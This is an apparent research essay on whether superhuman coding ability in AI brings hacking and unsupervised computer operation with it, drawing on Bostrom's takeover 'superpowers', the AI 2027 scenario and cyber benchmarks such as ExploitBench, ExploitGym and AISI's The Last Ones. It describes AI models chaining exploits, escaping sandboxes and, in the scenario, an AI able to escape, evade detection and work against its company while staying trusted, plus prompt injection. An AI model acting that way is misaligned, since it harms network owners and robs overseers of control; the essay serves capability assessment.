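# Capabilities that arrive with superhuman coding skill

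## The argument and the terms it needs

In many forecasts of advanced AI, AI systems first become superhuman at AI research, the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, and only later become dangerous in other ways, for instance by breaking into computer networks or disrupting a power grid. An AI that is superhuman at AI research but not yet at other abilities that confer power has a research-first profile. The gap is the time between when an AI becomes superhuman at AI research and when it reaches another dangerous capability.

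One objection to this picture is that coding skill may bring hacking skill with it. AI researchers work mostly by writing and running software, so an AI that replaces them has to be extraordinarily good with code, and a person that good with code is already some way toward being a hacker. If the same is true of AI, no AI will ever be superhuman at research alone. The gap between superhuman research and superhuman hacking would be zero, or negative if hacking came first.

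If research skill arrived before hacking skill, a company could use the gap to put a superhuman researcher to work on safety problems and better defences before any AI could break through those defences. Developers' safety policies also include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger protections. Developers who write these policies expecting research skill to come first may have the wrong protections ready. Experts convened by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagreed on how likely highly automated AI research is, but CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that companies often use new models to speed up their own research before releasing them. So if hacking skill arrives along with research skill, the first AI to have both will probably be at work inside a company before outsiders know much about it.

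*AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that dangerous capabilities may well arrive close together because they all depend on intelligence. This is a reason to doubt some people's hope that the capabilities will appear at different times, or in different models, so that researchers can study each in isolation. But the reasoning is loose, since chess also depends on intelligence and chess programs cannot hack. The argument from coding is more specific and easier to test.

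### Bostrom's list and the superhuman coder

The habit of treating research and hacking as separate abilities goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom named six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives them with their uses:

- intelligence amplification, for raising its own intelligence
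- strategizing, for planning far ahead and getting past opponents
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for seizing computers, funds and infrastructure that belong to others, and again for escaping control
- technology research, for inventing weapons, spying equipment or spacecraft
- economic productivity, for earning what the takeover would cost

Bostrom allowed that AIs might have very uneven skills, and that an AI strong in one area could use that strength to develop another. For example, an AI good at AI research might give itself social skills. In his takeover story, the AI improves itself first and then develops whatever superpowers it still lacks, so the gap lasts as long as that development takes. The objection from coding is stronger, because it implies that an AI good enough to do the research would have little hacking skill left to develop.

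A more recent forecast puts dates on these things. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a fictional scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Their invented company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AIs that can speed up AI research. The turning point is the superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming work of the best human engineers, faster and more cheaply. The authors also remark, early on, that the training environments that teach OpenBrain's first research model to code and browse the web on its own "also make it a good hacker". They do not dwell on it, but hacking keeps pace with research through the rest of the story:

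| Date in the scenario | Skill at AI research | Skill at hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 (Agent-1) | Great at helping with AI research | Good |
| January to February 2027 (Agent-2) | Almost level with top human experts at designing and carrying out experiments | A little below the best human hackers, with thousands of copies able to run at once |
| March 2027 (Agent-3) | Superhuman coder | No separate rating |
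| August to September 2027 (Agent-4) | Superhuman at all the mental work of AI research | Superhuman |

Even this forecast, which centres on research automation, contains no period in which an AI is superhuman at research but harmless at hacking. Near-expert hacking comes a month before the superhuman coder and about half a year before the superhuman researcher. Other capabilities lag research only briefly, since an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task arrives in December 2027, four months after the superhuman researcher. These dates are guesses, and the authors thought progress in 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. But the scenario does show that they never expected superhuman research ability to come before dangerous hacking ability.

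The same forecasters have since moved to a slightly weaker milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI reaches it when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he and his colleagues judged that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

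In that later update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was speeding up a company's programmers by a factor of 2 in mid-2026. He assumed that this factor, the uplift, grows so that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and he guessed that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. On these numbers, the models of mid-2026 were well short of the milestone, so any serious hacking ability they had came before the superhuman coder.

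### Terms from security and from training

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain some control. Finding the flaw and writing the exploit are separate jobs, and many flaws never lead to a working exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds it, so they have no fix ready.

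An AI agent is an AI model that acts in steps. It runs a command or opens a page, reads the result and chooses its next action. Scaffolding is the software around the model that supplies the tools and keeps track of the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is short for software engineering) predicts significant gains in usefulness from fairly simple improvements to scaffolding alone. Any test of an agent tests the model and its scaffolding together, so a poor result may be due to the scaffolding.

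Testers often put agents into a cyber range, a simulated network in which a human or an AI must carry out a multi-step attack. The attacker has to get in, explore the network, collect passwords or permissions, and move from machine to machine, so finding one flaw in one program is not enough.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. When the rewards are automatically checked, a program does the scoring, for instance by running tests on the model's code. In *When AIs Start Hacking* (Schneier on Security, 2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier described this sort of learning as needing formal rules, a goal and feedback. Chess has all three, and Schneier expected the ambiguity of most other systems to protect them from AI hacking for a while. Much of software is closer to chess, because it is clear whether code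 has passed its tests or an exploit has gained access.

### The premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Automating AI research requires superhuman software skill.
2. That skill brings certain other abilities with it: offensive hacking, and perhaps also the unsupervised operation of computers and some power over infrastructure.
3. Those abilities confer power.
4. So an AI that is superhuman at AI research also has power of other kinds, and the research-first profile is not clean.

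It is fairly safe to say that research requires software skill, but it clearly requires other skills too. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder at thirty times human speed, yet its algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, because coding labour has diminishing returns and the AIs still lack research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Real models have been similarly uneven. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes models that can move a large software project into another programming language in a week but often produce "slop" when they attempt novel research from start to finish. According to the post, the usual explanation is that automatically checked rewards favour tasks where good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart.

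This unevenness makes the objection stronger. If AI becomes skilled at coding before it develops research taste, the capabilities that come with coding skill will arrive before research is automated. An AI with strong research taste and mediocre coding would contradict the premise, but nobody seems to be building one. Research taste may also be catching up. The mid-2026 timelines update mentions preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

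Whether hacking confers power depends on how much power is meant. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, and an AI could be a better hacker than any living person without coming near that. Holden Karnofsky set a much lower bar in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. With that many copies, ordinary professional skill would be enough, particularly if, as Karnofsky believes, security holes are common and reasonably competent people can find many of them.

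The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued against Bostrom that large gains in intelligence need not bring large gains in power. He pointed out that brains grew enormously before humans appeared without bringing such gains. This is a good objection to reasoning from intelligence in general, but it has less force against arguments about hacking, because a successful hacker controls particular machines and we can examine what those machines do. Some hold money or secrets. Others are operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and production lines. Reaching these from an office network takes further steps that coding skill may not cover.

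### Three meanings of "brings with it"

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, and much of it comes from an ambiguity in the term "bundling", the tendency of one ability to bring another with it. This could happen in at least three ways.

Coding and hacking might be the same skill. Finding a bug to fix it involves much of the same work as finding one to exploit. If they are the same skill, scores on coding and hacking tests should rise together in every model, regardless of who trained it or how, and any attempt to remove hacking ability should damage coding ability. A single model that was excellent at coding but hopeless at hacking, even with good scaffolding and a determined tester, would be strong evidence against this view. There is already some reason to doubt it, because many good programmers have never written an exploit and would have to learn how, though they might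 learn quickly.

Alternatively, the skills might be distinct and general training might improve both, which is called transfer. A developer trains a model to write code, reason carefully and persist through long tasks, and the model becomes a better hacker although nobody aimed at that. Anthropic describes its Claude Mythos Preview model this way. The LessWrong post on sudden danger gives a small example: models have become decent at jailbreaking other models (talking them out of their refusals) without explicit training for it. The best evidence for transfer would be a model that improved at hacking even though its developer left security tasks out of its training. If its hacking stalled while its coding kept improving, transfer would look weak. The experiment is hard to run cleanly because ordinary internet text includes a lot of writing about security.

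Or developers might choose to train both coding and hacking. Customers want help defending their networks, governments are interested, and security exercises come with the automatic scoring that reinforcement learning needs. Targeted cyber training means training a model on security tasks specifically, rather than on general coding and reasoning. If a developer said it had done this and hacking scores then jumped without a matching jump in coding scores, that would suggest choice was the cause, though equally good hacking in models without such training would be evidence against it.

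All three explanations predict that coding and hacking scores will rise together, so a chart showing this is weak evidence for any one of them. But they differ greatly in what anyone could do about it. If coding and hacking are one skill, no developer can build a superhuman researcher that cannot hack. If the cause is transfer, a developer could perhaps hold hacking back somewhat, but would have to give something up. If the cause is choice, developers could restore the gap by choosing differently, but all the leading developers would have to do so for as long as the gap was meant to last. The *AI 2027* remark about shared training environments reads most naturally as a claim about transfer.

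### What an AI can do and what it does

The argument is about capability, which is easily confused with behaviour. Suppose a model can write an exploit for the remote-login software that a water company uses. That is a capability, and a tester can establish it on a private copy of the software. Willingness is whether the model would ever attack the company on its own initiative. Access is whether the machine it runs on has a route to the company's network. Safeguards are the refusals, classifiers and access rules that limit what a model does without removing what it can do. For example, the model might refuse a request for the exploit, or a separate program might block the answer.

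*AI 2027* distinguishes ability, motive and action fairly well. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably break into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, but *AI 2027* adds that this does not show whether it would "want" to. Agent-4 later has the skill to escape, is working against the company and even runs its cybersecurity. It does not try to escape, because it gains more by staying and being trusted.

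Good safeguards may well prevent harm, and developers sometimes point to them in answer to worries about hacking. But safeguards do not restore the gap, because the model still has the ability and anyone who gets around them can use it. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model, in February 2027. By August a Chinese company has trained the model further and is using it, and OpenBrain's rules about who may use it no longer have any effect.

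## From writing code to finding and exploiting flaws

Coding skill is most likely to carry over to hacking in the search for vulnerabilities, because most of that search is ordinary programming work. The searcher reads code and works out what its author assumed, for example that a file will never exceed a certain size, or that a user has already logged in when a certain function runs. The searcher then looks for an input that makes the assumption false, runs the program on it, and either confirms the flaw or goes back to reading.

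Debugging involves the same steps as finding a vulnerability. A programmer fixing a crash reads the code, guesses which assumption failed, builds a small input that triggers the failure, and runs it to check. The programmer usually starts with a symptom, such as a customer's complaint, and looks for the cause. Someone hunting for vulnerabilities has no symptom, may be reading code with nothing wrong in it, and has to think of inputs that no honest user would send. That takes suspicion and a lot of patience, but probably not much knowledge that a very good programmer lacks.

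*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic put its Mythos Preview model through this loop. The company announced the model on April 7, 2026 and gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers. The testers put a program and its source code in a sealed-off computing environment and prompted the model, in effect, to find a security vulnerability. Mythos Preview read the code, identified possible vulnerabilities and ran the program to check them, adding debugging code where that helped. It finished with either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing.

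To spread out the search, the testers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain interesting bugs. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention. This scaffolding is very simple, and a company could use nearly the same setup to have an AI fix ordinary bugs.

Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, are a large class of flaws that are easy to confirm, because existing tools catch them almost perfectly. When Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 bugs that its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had found, all 112 were genuine. Logic flaws are harder to confirm. If a login function lets someone in without a password, the program has not crashed or touched forbidden memory, so a tool has nothing to detect, and the searcher has to understand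 what a login function is for. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also found many logic flaws, including complete login bypasses, but they withheld the details because nobody had yet fixed the flaws.

### A worked example from FFmpeg

FFmpeg is a free library that nearly every major video service relies on. Researchers have tested it heavily by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. Mythos Preview nevertheless found a 16-year-old flaw in it, which the maintainers have since fixed.

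The flaw was in the code that decodes H.264, a common video format. H.264 cuts each frame into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the squares into numbered slices. When the decoder smooths the edge of a square, it sometimes needs the pixels of the neighboring square, but only if both belong to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table of each square's slice number.

Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold values from 0 to 65,535. Before decoding starts, FFmpeg fills every entry with 65,535 to mark that no slice owns that position yet. FFmpeg numbers the slices with a 32-bit counter and doesn't cap it. Real video uses a handful of slices per frame, so the counter normally stays far below 65,535. But the numbering starts at 0, so a frame with 65,536 slices has a slice numbered 65,535. When the decoder handles a square in that slice and checks a position that no slice owns,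 the two numbers match. The decoder then treats a neighbour that does not exist as part of the slice, writes outside its memory and crashes.

The unstated assumption was that no frame would ever contain 65,536 slices. Each piece of the code looks reasonable by itself, and a reader can see the problem only by noticing that the table is narrow, the marker is an ordinary number and the counter has no limit. Fuzzers probably missed the flaw because random files hardly ever contain that many slices in one frame. The marker dates from 2003 and was harmless until a rewrite in 2010 made it a vulnerability. Several hundred runs of Mythos Preview over FFmpeg, costing roughly $10,000, found this flaw and several others.

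This example requires only good programming. A maintainer with no interest in security could have found and fixed the same bug by thinking about the width of the table. The flaw is also not much use to an attacker, because it lets them write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

### Why exploitation is a further skill

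*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) points out that an input that triggers a bug shows only that the bug is reachable, and that an attacker may still be unable to do any harm with it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) goes further and calls triggering a bug and exploiting it fundamentally different tasks. A fuzzer can trigger a bug without any understanding.

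Exploitation is harder partly because a single flaw is rarely enough. Modern operating systems shuffle the layout of memory, so an attacker who can change something in memory does not know what they are changing. They usually need another flaw that reveals the layout. In nearly a dozen cases, Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

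Progress is also harder to see. A programmer fixing a bug usually has a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Someone building an exploit may try many things that all end in the same crash, with no sign of which attempt came closest. The worst case is the kernel, the core of the operating system. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) explain in *ExploitGym* that the kernel's memory is hard to predict because many processes share it, and that many kernel flaws depend on timing the attacker cannot fully control. A crashed kernel also leaves very little information about what went wrong.

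Browsers and operating systems contain defences designed to make an attacker fail, which ordinary programmers don't have to contend with. One is the sandbox, a barrier that keeps a compromised part of a program away from everything else. These defences still work quite often. Mythos Preview found a number of Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence.

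Carlini and colleagues describe exploit writing as "a mostly mechanical process" of chaining well-understood building blocks, and say that most human attackers also reuse known techniques. If so, a superhuman coder that could not write exploits would lack practice and persistence more than any special talent. Still, skill at finding vulnerabilities doesn't guarantee skill at exploiting them. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 was good at finding vulnerabilities, but its success rate at writing exploits on its own was close to zero.

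### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's own tests give the clearest before-and-after comparison because the company ran them on both models. One test uses projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points across about a thousand of these projects. The testers graded the worst crash from each run on five tiers, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over what the program does next (tier 5).

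Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 about 100 times, tier 3 once, and nothing higher. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, all on fully patched software. Simple crashes increased by a factor of perhaps two to four, while complete takeovers went from zero to ten. Ten in 7,000 is still a low rate, but these were single runs on software that Google fuzzes continuously.

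The contrast was greater in a test on Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, the component that runs code from web pages, and Mozilla fixed them in the next version. Anthropic then gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found and asked it to exploit them. A run counted as a success only if the exploit read and wrote a file on the target system. Several hundred runs cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits. Finding the flaws had cost about a tenth as much.

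Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits in 250 tries and gained partial control in another 29. This was a large improvement, but almost all of the successes relied on the same two bugs. The target was also a test program that imitated part of Firefox without its sandbox or other outer defences, so none of these exploits would have taken over an ordinary user's computer without further work.

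The model did produce complete attacks elsewhere. When the testers asked it to find bugs in the FreeBSD operating system and write exploits for them, it worked for several hours without human help, found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that let anyone on the internet take full control of a server. The target was relatively easy because the usual defences didn't apply to that piece of code. An outside company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

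Professional reviewers also checked Mythos Preview's severity ratings for the flaws it found. Across 198 reports, they agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 percent and were within one level of it in 98 percent. Rating severity requires working out what an attacker could do with a flaw, so this is some evidence of security knowledge beyond debugging. But Anthropic hired the reviewers and filtered the reports before sending them out, and the agreement rate doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed.

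### Two outside benchmarks

Academic researchers published two harder tests in May 2026, both with Anthropic's cooperation. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed source code and the patch that fixed it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Lee and Brumley divided the steps from there to full control into 16 achievements, which a program checks automatically. They gave each model three attempts per flaw and up to 300 turns per attempt, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which selected models reached each stage.

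| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside V8's sandbox | Some control outside the sandbox | Ran code of its own choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The publicly available models were not far behind at triggering flaws, but nearly all of them failed to get past the sandbox. More time would probably not have helped much, since failed runs did not tend to be the ones that used up all their turns. GPT-5.5 did complete the full exploit for one flaw when it used OpenAI's own scaffolding. One of Mythos Preview's successes used an exploit plan that Lee had once discussed with another human expert and rejected as too complicated to carry out reliably.

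Because these flaws were public, a model might have reproduced a published exploit from its training data. The benchmark changes the memory layout between rounds, so exploits with copied addresses fail, as 429 submissions did. But general techniques from the training data would still work, as they would for a human expert.

ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues, is broader, with 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, 898 in total. Each model started from an input that triggers the flaw and had two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. In the main experiment, with the standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 and Opus 4.6 on 15. These figures exclude many other runs that succeeded through a flaw other than the assigned one. Including those runs raises the totals to 226 for Mythos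 Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5, so counting only the assigned flaws overstates the difference between the two models.

The researchers repeated the successful runs with the defences back on. Mythos Preview succeeded again in 45 of 157 runs, GPT-5.5 in 21 of 120, and Opus 4.6 in none of 15. Defences that engineers have improved for decades therefore stopped most attacks, though far from all. The two-hour limit also reduced Mythos Preview's success count, because it was still adding successes after six hours, while Opus 4.6 stopped improving within about thirty minutes.

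Some of the low scores reflect a lack of persistence as well as a lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model than Opus 4.6, exploited only 7 flaws, and in the logs it often concluded that a flaw was unexploitable and gave up early. The developers' safety filters were off in these experiments, which were meant to measure capability. With OpenAI's default filters on, all of GPT-5.5's attempts failed, usually before it had taken any action.

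### How large the jump was

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, partly because GPT-5.5 matched the model on several tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reaches different conclusions about the model's ability to exploit flaws and its ability to find them.

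For exploitation, the researchers combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored about seven months ahead of the line (90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months), a level the trend would have reached around November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

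The sceptics saw no difference because some of the tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others were so easy for both models that neither could score much higher. The index also has weaknesses. Much of the jump comes from a few hard benchmarks, and for one of them, ExploitGym, the researchers had to estimate how many of the flaws could be exploited at all. They used 65 percent, based on what the benchmark's makers told them, and found that the exact figure made little difference. A jump in exploitation seems well established, but its size is uncertain.

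The case is weaker for discovery. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May, just after Mythos Preview became available to Anthropic's partners. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

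The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than its predecessors. A startup called AISLE found that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it among thousands of files. The curl result is harder to dismiss, although a program searched so heavily may have had few flaws left to find.

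Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too, and that it improved on them more by raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better. This is roughly what one would expect if finding flaws were close to ordinary coding, since the earlier models were already good programmers. The abrupt change came in exploiting flaws, for which coding ability had not been enough.

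### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It is the first model the company has rated Critical for cybersecurity, the top capability threshold in its safety policy. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

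Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, against 78.5 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the perfect score may be inflated, because the model's training data probably included old V8 flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw in the same software and exploited that instead. The perfect score therefore does not necessarily mean that Astra exploited all 41 assigned flaws. OpenAI also allowed up to five attempts and gave partial credit for intermediate steps, whereas Lee and Brumley counted full takeovers, so the 100 percent is not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 flaws out of 41.

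To get around the problem, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the end of Astra's training data. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 39.0 percent on this version and Sol 5.5 percent, though Sol was held back by the turn limit and reached 11.5 percent with fewer limits. Some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's rules, so the highest possible score is unknown. Astra's fall from 100 percent on the original to 39 percent suggests that memory had helped it a good deal, although the new flaws may also be harder. But Astra still scored more than three times as high as Sol did with fewer limits, on flaws that neither could have memorised. During the test it also found and used two zero-days that nobody had pointed out to it.

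On ExploitGym, Astra succeeded on 42.4 percent of the tasks and Sol on 30.3 percent. OpenAI used an updated version with 869 flaws and removed the time limit, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. If about 65 percent of the flaws are exploitable, as Epoch AI estimated for the original set, Astra exploited roughly two thirds of the exploitable ones. Anthropic's models had also improved. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 at least matches Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and clearly beats Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests.

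Astra improved on Sol less at finding flaws than at exploiting them. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can find known flaws in large JavaScript engines, the score rose from 79.1 to 85.4 percent, though scores that high have little room to rise. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Astra barely beat Sol, with 74.1 percent against 72.7, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 57.9 percent against 37.3. Because coding gains vary this much between benchmarks, a coding score alone is a poor guide to how well a model writes exploits.

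Another OpenAI test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges based on the kinds of software the company uses to contain its own AI systems. All but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 challenges and Sol on one. OpenAI also surrounds this software with virtual machines and other barriers, but a developer would want first-layer defences like these to hold while an AI did research inside them.

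The most demanding tests were on real, widely used products. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, standard research tools and web access, and let it run up to 64 helper copies of itself. The experts monitored safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, including an escape from its sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the adapted attack could run commands on a computer as soon as its browser opened a prepared web page. In the other test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws in a hardened operating-system kernel and use one of them to go from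 an ordinary account to full control.

An outside company, Irregular, got less alarming results on the hardest targets. Its FrontierCyber suite contains 226 challenges on current software and hardware, each with a stated objective but no planted flaw or set route to success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them and Sol 34. Astra's success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones, while Sol's was between 14 and 17 percent at each of these levels. The successes included zero-days in a widely used database and in mobile phones. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra did break into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but with the browser's sandbox turned off.

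This seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser and kernel results, which are the main evidence that Astra can defeat hardened systems. Both sets of results may well be right, since Irregular tried many different targets, while OpenAI set Astra on a few and gave it dozens of helper copies and many hours on each. OpenAI's two successes show that Astra can sometimes break through strong defences, but not how often. The results also come from OpenAI's own staff, who didn't name either product because the flaws might still be unpatched. By September 2026, an AI could probably find and exploit new flaws in much ordinary software, and could occasionally do so in the best-defended software if it had enough time and computing power.

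## Operating computers and networks without supervision

A working exploit gets an attacker into one program on one machine. To do much harm with it, the attacker must run commands there, find other machines within reach, and keep working for hours despite errors. Coding assistants do a harmless version of this work every day. They operate a computer to write and test software, so a model that practises coding also learns to operate computers.

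### How a coding assistant works

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to find out why the company's website has been down since the last update. The model can only write text, so it includes a command in an agreed format, and the scaffolding runs the command and adds the output to what the model reads next. The first command might fetch the latest error messages. These show that a file is missing, so the model searches for it, finds that the update renamed it, corrects the reference and restarts the site. If the site fails again, the model reads the new error and tries something else. It repeats this loop until it judges that it has reached the goal, or until it runs out of time or money.

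After the first message, a model can keep reading output and choosing the next command without human input. In security tests that Anthropic later examined, models alternated between reasoning and actions with no human turn, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. This loop works for any goal. Repairing a website and stealing its customer list require different knowledge, but the loop is the same and the scaffolding can be identical.

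The commands usually go to a command line, where a user operates the computer by typing. The user can read and change files, install and start programs, create accounts, and log in to other machines. Most servers have no screen attached, and the people who look after them work this way. A model that can do a job on one machine can write a script, a short program that runs a series of commands, to do it on a thousand. It can also write tools it lacks.

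A coding assistant with a command line can do nearly everything the owner of the account it is using could do at that machine. It cannot exceed the account's permissions unless it has an exploit that gets past them. The same model may therefore be able to do very little on a locked-down test machine and a great deal on a system administrator's laptop.

Some programs have no text commands. A model can operate them through scaffolding that sends it a picture of the screen, carries out the mouse click or typing it chooses, and sends a new picture. This is slower than using text commands, and the model may misread a small icon, but it lets the model use software built only for people, such as an accounting package or a website's registration form. An attacker could do most of the work inside a network with text commands. Screenshots are more useful for dealing with outside services, for instance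 when an operation requires an online account.

Reading web pages and other people's documents also exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text to hijack the agent. In OpenAI's automated tests, the share of these attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77 percent to 0.21 percent with GPT-6 Astra. Prompt injection matters more when an agent works unsupervised, because nobody is there to notice that it has begun following a stranger's instructions.

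### Coding scores and operating scores

Every good coding agent can operate a command line to some extent, but models with similar coding scores can differ sharply in how well they operate a computer. Astra barely beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE, but it was more than 20 points ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of jobs that an agent has to do through a command line.

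OpenAI describes Astra as state of the art in computer use, browsing and software engineering. The software engineering claim is open to argument, since noze.it's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* reports that the model came third on a coding agent index. So the best model at operating computers may well not be the best at writing code.

Astra also scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games without instructions, where the player has to discover the controls and the goal by trying things. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. The games are far simpler than an office network, but learning an unfamiliar system by acting on it and watching what happens is a large part of what an intruder does. A model that could only write code to a specification would be bad at this.

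Coding skill seems to guarantee some ability to operate computers, but the best operators also need other abilities, probably including persistence and judgement about what to try next. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites results implying that the length of the software tasks AI can handle has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Longer tasks depend more on these other abilities, because the agent has more chances to lose track of what it is doing.

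### The Last Ones

An attack on a network is a long job of this kind. AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and for a time it relied mostly on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But each exercise tests one skill in isolation, and real attacks require dozens of steps across many machines.

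AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a network of about 20 machines in four separate parts, with the attacker starting without login details. The attacker does start with a connection to the network, so the range does not test the ability to gain one.

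Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, or about 75 million words (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The models were still making progress when they reached the token limit, so AISI expected a higher limit would have produced better results.

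Other models soon caught up. GPT-5.5 solved the range in 2 of 10 attempts at first and in 3 of 10 in later testing. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 and also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck, but the difference between some successes and none is less likely to be luck when several models show it. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, got about as far as Anthropic's older Opus 4.5.

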